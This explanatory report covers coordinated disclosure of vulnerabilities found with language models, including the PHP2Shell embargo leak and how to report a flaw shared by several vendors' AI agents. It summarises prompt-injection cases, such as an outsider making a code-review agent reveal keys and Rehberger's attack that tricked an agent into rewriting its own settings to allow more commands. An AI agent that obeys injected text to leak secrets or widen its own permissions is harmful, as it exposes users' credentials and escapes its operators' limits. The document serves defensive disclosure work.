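Discoveries don't arrive at a constant rate, because a new tool or a post about a similar attack can send many people to the same code in the same week. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

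The independence assumption also fails, because one researcher often tests several products, as Guan and Meged did. If the same people are searching all five agents, the chance that somebody finds at least one flaw is below 18% but at least 4%, and any discovery is more likely to expose several products at once. The formula also treats all finders alike, even though an attacker ends the embargo's protection without anyone noticing, while a second honest researcher who reports privately leaves the embargo intact.

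### Estimates from 2017

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied a private collection of exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the vendor does not yet know about). The Intercept (2017) reports that outsiders found about 6% of these vulnerabilities in a typical year and 40% over the collection's 14 years. Ablon's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* puts the yearly figure at 5.7% and the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years.

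A constant rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would give about 56% over 14 years, well above RAND's 40%. Some of the gap may exist because not every exploit was in the collection for the whole period. A gap would also be expected if some flaws are harder to find than others, since people would find the easy ones early, leaving the harder ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found significant differences in rediscovery between types of vulnerability.

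*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher estimate. Of the more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in its dataset, 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share was about 14% within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120. A constant rate fits the first two figures almost exactly but would predict 26% by day 120, so second discoveries evidently slowed after about three months. This makes a yearly average misleading for a 90-day embargo. Spreading 15% evenly over the year gives 4% for the first 90 days, a fifth of the Android figure.

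The two estimates differ partly because they describe different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws that somebody had kept for use in attacks, and people who collect exploits presumably prefer flaws that others will not find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws in popular products that many people were already examining.

Neither estimate measures the danger directly. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept that RAND had counted only discoveries that became public. Criminals and intelligence agencies keep theirs secret, and those are the discoveries that make an embargo risky.

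### Duplicate reports in 2026

Language models have since made it much easier to look for flaws. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started a discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list for people who maintain such software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk of parallel rediscovery, and said he was tempted to assume that anyone could find what a language model had found.

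Several developers replied that they had seen duplicate reports. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a lead developer of the Linux kernel, said that duplicates were reaching his team within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, which shares files between computers, were reported more than once.

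These are impressions rather than counts, and Bagnall does not say how far apart the reports were. They also come from well-known projects that attract a lot of attention. Still, only the people who receive reports can notice duplicates, and three of them in different projects described the same thing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a third of flaws get a second finder within 90 days, about ten times the rate in the first calculation. The table shows, for both rates, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in at least one product.

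| Length of embargo | One product, 15% a year | Five products, 15% a year each | One product, a third in 90 days | Five products, a third in 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| 30 days | 1% | 6% | 13% | 49% |
| 90 days | 4% | 18% | 33% | 87% |
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 56% | 98% |

Shortening a single product's embargo from 90 days to 30 hardly matters at the lower rate, but removes most of the risk at the higher rate. With five products at the higher rate, a secret has only a 50% chance of lasting even 30 days. So the answer to Stanley's question is yes for most single flaws, but only partly yes for a pattern that many vendors share.

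The figures still overstate the danger to users, because most of the second finders in these accounts reported the flaw. The number of attackers who find the same flaws and don't report them is unknown.

### The PHP embargo

The best-documented recent case of parallel discovery involves PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker take over a server without a password. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. On 30 July, the security company Calif began searching PHP with OpenAI's tools.

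Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and Tom's Hardware writes that OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day. The security company Wiz, which Google owns, found it on 19 August and reported it on 24 August, according to the company timelines in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). A second company had therefore found the flaw eight days after Calif's report, with about two months of the embargo left. (Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with an additional vulnerability instead, but Adam and Volz (2026), in *What is PHP?*, also say that Wiz independently reported the same ones.)

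It is unclear how independent these discoveries were. Hindustan Times attributes them to two members of an AI cyber-defence consortium led by OpenAI. Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon more. Two teams using the same model to examine the same program in the same month are more likely to find the same flaw than two unconnected teams. But Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who found the flaw, says he used no special model and no tools that others couldn't get. If so, an attacker could have found the flaw the same way.

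Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public, against one of the decoy servers it runs to observe attacks. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it remains unclear how the attacker knew about them. The attacker may have found the flaws independently, or someone may have leaked them, since by then many people had been working on the fix or preparing to distribute it.

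Leaks broke the embargo in the end. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's chronology. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media, and the Foundation announced that it would release the fix a day early, at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The next morning, Chainguard, a distributor of secure versions of other people's software, released the fix more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study it before most users could install it.

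A consultant who was one of the first people to post about the flaws later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes him as saying that his contact had told him there was no embargo. The formula does not account for this kind of accident. Every person who learns the secret adds to the risk of a leak, so a flaw that several vendors share is harder to keep secret because more people need to know about it.

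The damage so far seems smaller than governments feared when they took websites offline. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws are hard to exploit on a real server. The break-ins were serious, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attackers installing backdoors on security gateways from 30 October.

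The same article covers 18 other PHP flaws fixed in November, one of which the company Depthfirst found with AI. These suggest that interest in a product comes in bursts, although they are different flaws and so do not count as rediscoveries. A vendor that estimates its risk from a quiet year could badly misjudge the risk in the month after a famous bug.

### Three models, one shared finding

Jacob Bachmeyer, one of the most active contributors to the oss-security discussion, thinks that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. An experiment by the security company Echo, published on 18 November 2026, suggests otherwise. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source packages using the same harness. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the models flagged 121 distinct potential issues in total.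 Of these, 100 were each flagged by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Many of the 121 findings may be false alarms. Echo tested only findings that a model had rated high or critical, and 42 of the 55 it tested passed an automated check. False alarms are unlikely to coincide, so they lower the overlap.

Each model in Echo's test also ran only once, and a model's findings can vary between runs. Snyk (2026) had Claude review the same code five times with the same prompt and harness. Of 161 findings that did not match Snyk's reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Findings that did match the list were stable. Some of the disagreement in Echo's test would probably have appeared between two runs of the same model. The stable results suggest that people will keep finding the more recognisable bugs.

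Results are similarly mixed for bugs that are already public. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three models three attempts at each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Newer models have overtaken all three, so current rates are probably higher. Combining three runs also substantially improved most models' coverage in an experiment by the company Aikido with ten models and 32 recent vulnerabilities, described by PentesterLab (2026).

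Echo's result is compatible with the duplicates that Lang and Kroah-Hartman described, because rediscovery can be likely when many people search, even if any two searches overlap little. Suppose each search independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular bug. Two searches would rarely both find it, but if 50 people each run one, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds it.

A flaw pattern is easier to rediscover than any single bug, because finding any one example can reveal it. Suppose the same design weakness has produced 100 separate bugs across several vendors' agents, and two teams each find five of them at random. The two lists have about a 77% chance of sharing no bugs. In that case, a comparison like Echo's would show no overlap, even though both teams would know the pattern and could each look for the other 95. Pillar and Microsoft were in roughly this position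 in April. The bugs they had found were in different products but worked by the same mechanism.

That example assumes that both teams recognise what their five bugs have in common, which is easy to get wrong. Some evidence also suggests that researchers may not agree much more on kinds of flaw than on individual bugs. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared four models on two codebases and found that only two of 53 categories of vulnerability were caught by all four. The comparison is limited because the company had not confirmed that the findings were real, and one model searched only one of the codebases. Nobody appears to have run such a test on AI agents, so it is plausible but unproven that the patterns shared by agents' bugs are much easier to rediscover than the individual bugs.

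### Should maintainers refuse embargoes?

Bachmeyer wants maintainers to treat any flaw found with a publicly available language model as already public. He argues that secrecy can delay the patch, since developers must keep the work away from their usual public channels, and that it has no benefit if somebody else has already found the flaw with the same tool. An honest finder sends the maintainer a duplicate report, but an attacker uses the flaw against users while the maintainer keeps it secret. The maintainer cannot tell which has happened, so Bachmeyer would refuse the embargo and fix the flaw in public as fast as possible.

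Some experienced maintainers are moving in this direction. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, said he was increasingly treating such bugs as public, and that embargoes "now play against security". Renaud Allard replied that they always had. Stanley complained that his projects' private process was "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports, even though they already limited embargoes to 90 days. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed to kernel and DNS server maintainers who seemed to agree with him.

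The main objection came from ROI AI, a poster who wrote from a sales address and whom Bachmeyer suspected of being a bot. ROI AI argued that private reports let maintainers work to their own schedule, and that publication helps attackers. The poster also doubted that duplicates were common, having sent about a dozen reports to one project without being told that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many projects no longer reply to bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence that the reports were original.

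He had a weaker answer to the point about attackers. A flaw is much less dangerous when one attacker might know about it than when every attacker does. Even at the higher rate in the table, a 90-day embargo on a single product leaves a two-thirds chance that nobody else has found the flaw, and publishing right away reduces that chance to zero. Refusing the embargo makes sense only if it speeds up the fix enough to make up for the added risk.

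A short period of secrecy might be enough for a bug that takes an afternoon to fix, but PHP's developers needed two months because the repair involved major changes to the language's engine. Doing that work in public would have shown attackers where to look long before users could install a fix. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, written after the leak, defends embargoes on similar grounds and blames the people who raced to publish first.

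Tarreau's compromise is to merge and release the fix quickly but leave unneeded details out of the public description. Another developer objected in the same discussion that this hides security fixes from people who build on the software, who don't have time to study every change and do miss some. Tarreau's method is a silent fix and has the same drawback as Anthropic's unannounced repairs to Claude Code's sandbox.

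It may not keep attackers from learning about the flaw either. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a patch into a working attack, so it matters more that everyone receives the fix at the same time. He therefore defends coordinated fixes even if flaws are becoming harder to keep secret. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can build exploits from public clues. Bagnall adds that much depends on how people install the software, since some programs on his colleagues' computers update themselves, while upgrading a large cloud system can be a full-time job.

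Both sides were talking about open-source software, where outsiders can help fix a flaw once they know about it. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, only the vendor can change the code, so refusing an embargo puts pressure on the vendor but doesn't bring it any help with the repair. But the vendor can update every customer at once, which removes most of Bagnall's worry about attackers studying the patch. A hosted agent should therefore need a shorter embargo than PHP did, unless the same flaw is still unfixed in somebody else's product.

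## How should a researcher report a flaw that several vendors share?

A researcher should privately tell every vendor whose product is known to have the flaw, give them all the same publication date, and ask a neutral coordinator for help as soon as one of them stops replying. If that vendor stays silent, its users need a warning that leaves out details that would help someone attack the other vendors' products. Most of this advice comes from guidance for ordinary software. It is harder to follow with AI agents, because the researcher may not know which other products have the flaw, and bug bounty terms can restrict whom the researcher may ask.

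### Two teams, two vendors

Suppose Team A finds that an outsider can make vendor X's code-review agent read keys left in a neighbouring process. It reports this to X on day 0. X confirms receipt the same day, but the two sides never agree on a publication date. On day 14, Team B reports the same mechanism in vendor Y's agent to Y, which reproduces the attack and asks for 90 days, until day 104. Neither team knows about the other. By day 45, Team A has written to X several times and has heard nothing since the first reply. (The gap between the reports is close to the one between Pillar's and Microsoft's in April 2026, but the silence is invented.)

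If Team A publishes a full account on day 45, X's customers can protect themselves. But anyone who reads it will know where to look for keys in Y's agent, and Y will have had only 31 days to work on a fix. X could cause the same problem by publishing its own fix, even if Team A publishes nothing. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) warns in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products.

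If Team A keeps waiting, X's customers stay at risk, and the team doesn't know for how long. X may have lost the report, fixed the flaw quietly, or known about it already, or it may be planning a joint announcement with other vendors. Team A can narrow this down by repeating the attack on its own account. Because the flaw is in the harness, a failed attempt would be fairly good evidence of a fix. It wouldn't show whether X had told customers to replace their keys, or whether anyone had told Y.

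Both teams also lack the warning that a second report would provide. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC advises a vendor that receives a second, independent report of a secret flaw to consider fixing and publishing it sooner, since people are evidently finding it easily. Here, two teams found the same mechanism within two weeks, but each vendor has only one report. In a 2015 draft, a working group at the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered a "silent leak", in which everyone wrongly believes an embargo is holding, worse than a public leak. Neither team in the example could detect a silent leak.

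### Guidance from ordinary software

In *Multiparty CVD*, CERT/CC distinguishes two ways several products can have the same vulnerability. In a vertical case, the products all use the same faulty component, so one vendor writes the fix and the others install it. In a horizontal case, several vendors have made the same mistake in their own code, and each has to write its own fix. The flaw in the two code-review agents is a horizontal case, which is harder to coordinate.

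CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare, but they can be very large. It once coordinated with thousands of vendors after finding more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to check the security of their connections properly, partly because many developers had independently made the same errors. CERT/CC notes that such errors can spread when people copy examples from books and tutorials, much as Google's workflow templates spread a risky setup to several of its own projects. Horizontal cases may be less rare for agents than for older software because so many agents are built on the same platforms.

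FIRST uses httpoxy to show what can happen when nobody checks whether other vendors share a flaw. Httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to programs, first came to light in 2001. People rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how it affected similar products until 2016, when an attack appeared in the wild. That investigation led to 14 CVEs. Any of the earlier finders could have reported the flaw properly to one vendor and still left most users unprotected.

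*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) presents Vultron, a set of rules that CERT/CC developed to make large disclosure cases with several parties more manageable. Under its *Embargo Principles*, an embargo must have a definite end date, and nobody may keep extending it to delay publication indefinitely. An embargo is an informal agreement, so anyone can refuse it or leave. People who know about the flaw should keep it secret while an embargo is active, but that duty lapses if nobody accepts a proposed embargo in reasonable time. Under these rules, Team A no longer has a duty to X to keep the flaw secret by day 45.

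The best-known precedent is Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in how processors run instructions before determining whether they are needed. Several teams found them independently in 2017. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm in June, and the companies planned to publish together on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to make large changes in public code, and outsiders began to work out why. The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days early.

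The embargo kept the flaws secret for seven months, long enough for the biggest companies to prepare many of their fixes, so it was not a failure. But it leaked in the way FIRST describes, through somebody's repair work. Agents with open-source harnesses have the same weakness. In one small example, Anthropic published a fix to its sandbox library four days before Claude Code's users received it. More than one team contacted Intel, so it could see that other people were finding the flaws. Neither vendor in the example has that advantage.

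CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* asks why vendor A's customers should stay vulnerable because vendor B is slow, and why B's customers should face extra risk because A is fast. It concludes that there is "no single right answer", but suggests reminding vendors that they will have to deal with each other again, since a company that keeps publishing early may not be told about the next flaw. This gives companies a reason to cooperate once they are talking to each other. It has less effect on AI vendors, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors.

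### What each approach would do on day 45

Full private coordination means keeping the flaw secret until X and Y both have fixes. This protects Y's users best, but Team A doesn't know that Y is affected and X isn't answering, so the team has nobody to coordinate with. Even if the two teams found each other, X could delay the warning forever by doing nothing. CERT/CC doesn't recommend waiting that long. Its *Early Termination* allows participants to end an embargo when enough vendors are ready, taking into account the vendors' market share, how fixes reach users and how much harm an attack could do. If Y were ready and X were not, publishing would protect Y's customers but put X's at some risk. That seems acceptable here, because X has had two weeks longer and hasn't asked for more time.

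A fixed deadline works well when one vendor is involved, because the vendor can't delay publication. Under Project Zero's long-standing 90-day rule, Team A would publish on day 90 whatever X did, and it wouldn't need to guess why X was silent. But the rule works badly when two teams start their clocks separately. Team B's 90 days run until day 104, so Y's users could face a public attack for up to two weeks even though both teams followed the rule. A shorter deadline makes this worse, because Y would have had only 16 days to prepare a fix when Team A published under a 30-day rule, compared with 76 under the 90-day rule.

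Security researcher Michael Bargury argues that not every successful attack on an agent belongs in this process. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on his blog mbgsec, he says that private reporting helps when a vendor can fix the flaw, and that vendors cannot fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one piece of injected text, somebody finds another that works, often the same day, so calling the first one "fixed" gives users false confidence. He would treat injections like malware. Researchers don't privately report each new virus to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows, because running programs from strangers is a risk of any general-purpose computer. They publish what they find as quickly as possible so that others can defend themselves.

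The comparison is weak because, as Bargury notes, people usually share malware's hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise a file but doesn't let anyone recreate it. Injected text has no useful equivalent, because changing a few words changes the fingerprint and may leave the attack working, and publishing the text itself publishes the attack. His best reply would be that this gives attackers little if they can write their own version in an afternoon, and he is probably right about the injection alone.

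But Bargury makes an exception that covers the example. He accepts that vendors make risky design choices by mistake, and he wants disclosures to address an agent's architecture instead of a particular prompt. Leaving keys where an agent can read them is an architectural mistake that X can correct, so by his reasoning Team A should report it privately. His argument would permit the team to publish only the wording that worked on the model, which is the least useful thing for X's customers to know.

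For his series of August 2025, Rehberger tested at least ten products and gave vendors a deadline to respond before he published. According to Willison, several of the posts explained that Rehberger was publishing so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk. Vendors' responses varied widely. Amp had fixed its flaw. The flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot had CVEs, the only two mentioned in Willison's summaries of the first fifteen reports. Devin, a coding agent that Rehberger spent $500 testing, had no protection against injected commands, and he published three reports about it in three days. Many other vendors had not fixed their flaws within 90 or 120 days.

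This approach would get a warning to X's customers by about day 90 or 120. Someone who tests ten agents for the same weaknesses will probably also discover that Y has the flaw, which Team A never did. However, publishing one report a day can expose the vendors whose reports come later. On 5 August, Rehberger described how Amp's agent could be tricked into rewriting its own settings to allow more commands. A week later he described nearly the same attack on Copilot. It is unconfirmed whether GitHub's fix had reached users by 5 August. If it hadn't, anyone who read the Amp report had a week to try the idea on Copilot. Rehberger could have avoided that risk by publishing both reports on the same day.

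### Whom to tell, and when

Team A's most useful step would be to try the same mechanism on similar agents soon after day 0, as Guan did after his first finding. It should concentrate on agents that run on the same platform and hold keys in a similar way, because those are the ones a published account would endanger. It doesn't need to test every product that reads strangers' text.

A researcher should send each affected vendor its own report, with steps that reproduce the flaw in that vendor's product. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs include how often undesirable ones appear, partly because these figures help identify flaws that transfer between systems. Team A should therefore give the injection's success rate separately from the evidence that the harness exposes the keys. The report should also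 say when the team intends to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but of the 12 reporting systems they studied, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it.

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* calculates how the risk of a leak grows as more parties are told, assuming each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking. With ten parties, the chance that the secret holds is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. With 100 it is about 90%, and with 1,000 it is about 37%. CERT/CC has notified even more parties than that, telling 1,643 vendors about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. Two vendors are a much smaller group, although each may involve dozens of employees. The added risk of a leak is small compared with the benefit of giving Y's users any protection at all.

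When a researcher adds a vendor to an existing embargo, CERT/CC recommends in *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* that the vendor accept the terms before seeing the report. Bounty forms that require full details at once make this difficult, but the researcher can instead send a short email asking for a security contact and proposing a disclosure date. If vendors want different dates, CERT/CC's rule of thumb is to accept the earliest and then discuss extending it. But if one vendor always publishes within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the researcher can wait two weeks before telling that vendor, so that everyone can publish at the same time.

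Team A shouldn't wait until day 45 to involve a coordinator. CERT/CC offers to help when a case involves several vendors or when a vendor stops replying, so a sensible time to ask is after two weeks of silence, on day 14, when Team B was sending its own report to Y. A coordinator can't force X to answer, but it may know someone at X who will. It can also look for other affected products and publish its own notice if X never responds.

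On day 45, X only just meets CERT/CC's definition of a non-responsive vendor. If the two sides have not agreed on a publication date, the researcher must have tried repeatedly to make contact, gone at least two weeks without a reply, and waited at least six weeks since the vendor's last message. X reached the six-week limit on day 42. If it had sent a "we're looking into it" on day 10, Team A would have to wait until day 52. If X had agreed to publish on day 90 and then stopped replying, the test would not apply until day 90, so a vendor can get more time by agreeing to a date and ignoring it than by never agreeing to one.

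### What to publish and what to hold back

Publication can happen in stages. FIRST describes a compromise in which a researcher or vendor begins by announcing that a vulnerability exists, naming the product, the worst possible impact and where more information will appear, without hinting at how the attack works. In April 2016, the OpenSSL project announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws five days later. This let administrators arrange to be at work that day and gave attackers little information.

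Team A could use the same idea after day 45. CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a copy a few days before publishing, to give it a last chance to prepare. In the warning, Team A could tell X's customers that outsiders may be able to obtain the keys their agent holds, and advise them to restrict the agent to trusted contributors, replace the keys and check old logs. Team A should leave out the injected text, where the agent finds the keys, and how to extract them.

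This would be less discreet than OpenSSL's notice, because OpenSSL could wait for a patch, whereas X's customers have none and need instructions that inevitably suggest what kind of attack to expect. But attackers have known since at least Guan's post in April 2026 that code-review agents can leak keys. Naming X's agent as another example adds little to that, though saying exactly where it leaves the keys would add much more and would apply to Y as well.

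The researcher should publish the details once both vendors have fixed the flaw, or on day 104 if that comes first. Waiting longer would give Y more than the 90 days it asked for and keep other vendors from checking their own agents, which is how httpoxy survived for 15 years.

| Day | Team A | Vendor Y and Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports to X, proposes a publication date and starts testing similar agents | |
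| 14 | Writes to X again and asks CERT/CC for help | Team B reports to Y |
| 15–44 | Keeps writing to X; if it finds that Y is affected, proposes a shared date | Y works on its fix and accepts or negotiates the date |
| 45 | Treats X as non-responsive and sends it a copy of the warning | Y receives a copy too, if anyone knows it is affected |
| About 50 | Publishes the warning without the mechanism | Y can use the notice to prepare its own |
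| 104 at the latest | Publishes the details | Team B publishes at the same time |

Two events would override this timetable. Under CERT/CC's rules, an embargo ends immediately if information about the flaw becomes public, and should end early if there is evidence of attacks. In either case, Team A should publish whatever protective advice it has, and both vendors should do the same even if their fixes aren't ready. CERT/CC points out that even a simple acknowledgement from a vendor can help users decide how to respond.

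### Where FLARE-AI would send the report

The plan depends on someone noticing that X and Y share a flaw. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant to make that more likely by letting a researcher prepare one report and send it to several organisations.

Team A would first answer yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and even the fullest report has no more than 30. FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system named in the report. Team A can send the file to some or all of them, or download it and handle everything itself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

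The automatic suggestions probably wouldn't lead Team A to Y, because they depend on which system the researcher names and Team A knows only about X. They also rely partly on the model's name, so they could direct a report to the company that trained the model when the fault is in another company's harness.

A human reviewer would have a better chance. One available recipient is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage disclosure cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team will review reports sent there and, where warranted, contact other affected vendors. They can also issue CVEs. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team and advised the project, says a person reporting a flaw usually isn't checking whether other vendors "share the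 same structural weakness". If both teams in the example chose CERT/CC as a recipient, it would have both reports by day 14. If only Team A did, the reviewers would have to think of testing Y themselves.

Team A would need to choose the report's recipients carefully. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that FLARE-AI preselects incident databases as well as developers and coordinators. Some of those databases are public, and sending one an unfixed flaw could accidentally end the embargo, so the team should deselect them until it is ready to publish. It is unconfirmed whether FLARE-AI asks recipients to accept an embargo before they see a report, as CERT/CC recommends.

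There is little evidence yet that the system works. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of the security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. These testers complained about confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers changed the form. The tests suggest that people can fill it in, but do not show that reports reach the right vendors or lead to faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. When the demonstration version opened on 1 July, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part.

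Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With only two vendors, Team A would save perhaps an hour or two. The main benefit in this example would come from CERT/CC's reviewers, and Team A can already reach them through CERT/CC's own form.

### When a bounty's terms forbid the warning

A team that reports through a bounty programme may have given up the right to warn anyone else. CERT/CC distinguishes an embargo from a non-disclosure agreement, which is a binding contract. A researcher who breaks an embargo loses some goodwill, but one who breaks a bounty programme's terms can lose the reward and, in some programmes, the safe harbour.

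HackerOne's rules show how far these terms can differ from the usual guidance. Under version 1.3 of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, from July 2026, researchers cannot ask to publish until the vendor has closed the report. If the vendor ignores the request, they must follow up at least every 30 days and wait 180 days, and even then the programme's own policy can forbid publication. If X closed the report on day 45 and ignored a request made that day, Team A would have to wait until day 225. If X never closed it, the 180 days would apparently never begin. Under CERT/CC's standard, the team could have published on day 45.

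Researchers may still face restrictions on publishing after a vendor rejects their report. Project Zero and CERT/CC consider researchers free to publish once a vendor declines to act. But on HackerOne, researchers need the vendor's agreement to publish a report closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable, and some programmes prohibit publication altogether. Private programmes require secrecy by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join them.

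These rules mainly cover publishing, and the terms are often unclear about whether a researcher may privately tell Y. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) examine the agreements that researchers sign to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving weapons such as biological and chemical agents. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved findings outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that it is legally ambiguous whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them.

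A vendor can remove this ambiguity with a single clause. Anthropic did so in a newer, unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Researchers sign no agreement, and the programme explicitly allows them to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar exceptions in every such agreement, along with permission to notify governments. Their proposals concern jailbreaks, but Team A would benefit from the same clause.

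Anthropic's ordinary disclosure policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies. Under terms like those, it is safest for Team A to reproduce the flaw on Y's agent and write to Y only about that agent. If the team can't test Y's product, perhaps because Y sells it only to large companies, any useful warning would have to describe what happened at X, which requires X's permission. Telling CERT/CC about X's flaw could also require X's permission, because a coordinator is a third party too.

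Team A should therefore settle these questions before submitting anything. It could ask X for written permission to contact a coordinator and the other affected vendors, or it could take the report to CERT/CC first and let CERT/CC contact X. Going to CERT/CC first may mean losing the bounty, but Guan's three payments came to only $1,937. Losing the safe harbour, X's promise not to sue, would matter more, so the team should check whether it covers people who report through a coordinator.

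## What notices and rules would get the warning to users?

A vendor can tell users about a flaw through a CVE, an advisory, a release note or a warning in its documentation. For most agents, an advisory is the most useful because it has room to explain how to respond to an attack that may already have happened. A CVE helps mainly where customers install the software and scan for old versions. The CVE Program's rules allow CVEs for hosted agents and some design weaknesses. But neither those rules nor the EU's new reporting law yet requires a vendor to announce an agent flaw that nobody has exploited.

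### What each notice lets a user do

Suppose an outsider can make an agent reveal the keys it holds, and the vendor has just fixed the flaw. One customer has pinned the agent's package to an old version, another runs a desktop agent that updates itself, and a third uses an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers.

| Notice | Pinned package | Self-updating desktop agent | Hosted service |
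|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A scanner flags the old version, so the team knows to upgrade | A scanner finds computers that missed the update | Scanners have nothing to inspect; the customer can quote the number when asking the vendor about exposure |
| Advisory | The team can upgrade, replace keys and search old logs | The user can check the version, replace keys and review what the agent did before the update | The customer can compare the affected dates with its own use, replace keys and search its records |
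| Release note | Helps someone who is already considering an upgrade | Explains a change that has usually happened already | Dates the change, if the vendor publishes notes at all |
| Documentation warning | Helps someone who is choosing or configuring the agent | Helps the user decide which folders and accounts to connect | Helps the customer decide which data to connect |

Customers who have pinned a package to stop updates depend most on the CVE, because they have little reason to read release notes. Guan complained that nothing would alert such users of Anthropic's review agent.

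Users of a self-updating agent may still need to replace their keys after an update, but they can easily assume that the update fixed everything. Some companies block automatic updates, and a CVE helps them find the computers that still run the vulnerable version.

Customers of a hosted service have no version number to look up, so they need the vendor's notice to give dates. If the vendor announces that the service was vulnerable from 1 December to 3 March, customers can work out which keys to replace.

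A release note can work nearly as well as an advisory if the vendor labels the change as a security fix and includes instructions, but many users probably never open release notes.

### Hosted services and design weaknesses under the CVE rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. They set both requirements and recommendations for numbering authorities, and most of the rules that matter for agents are recommendations.

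An authority must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on whether a product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the authority must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". It must omit the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers install, as it might with an agent sold in both forms. A record can identify the affected product by date as well as by version, which suits a service that its vendor changes every week.

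An authority should publish a flaw and give it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act on it or assess the risk. A flaw in a hosted agent that may have leaked customers' keys meets both tests. A minor flaw may meet neither if the vendor has fixed it completely and customers have nothing left to check.

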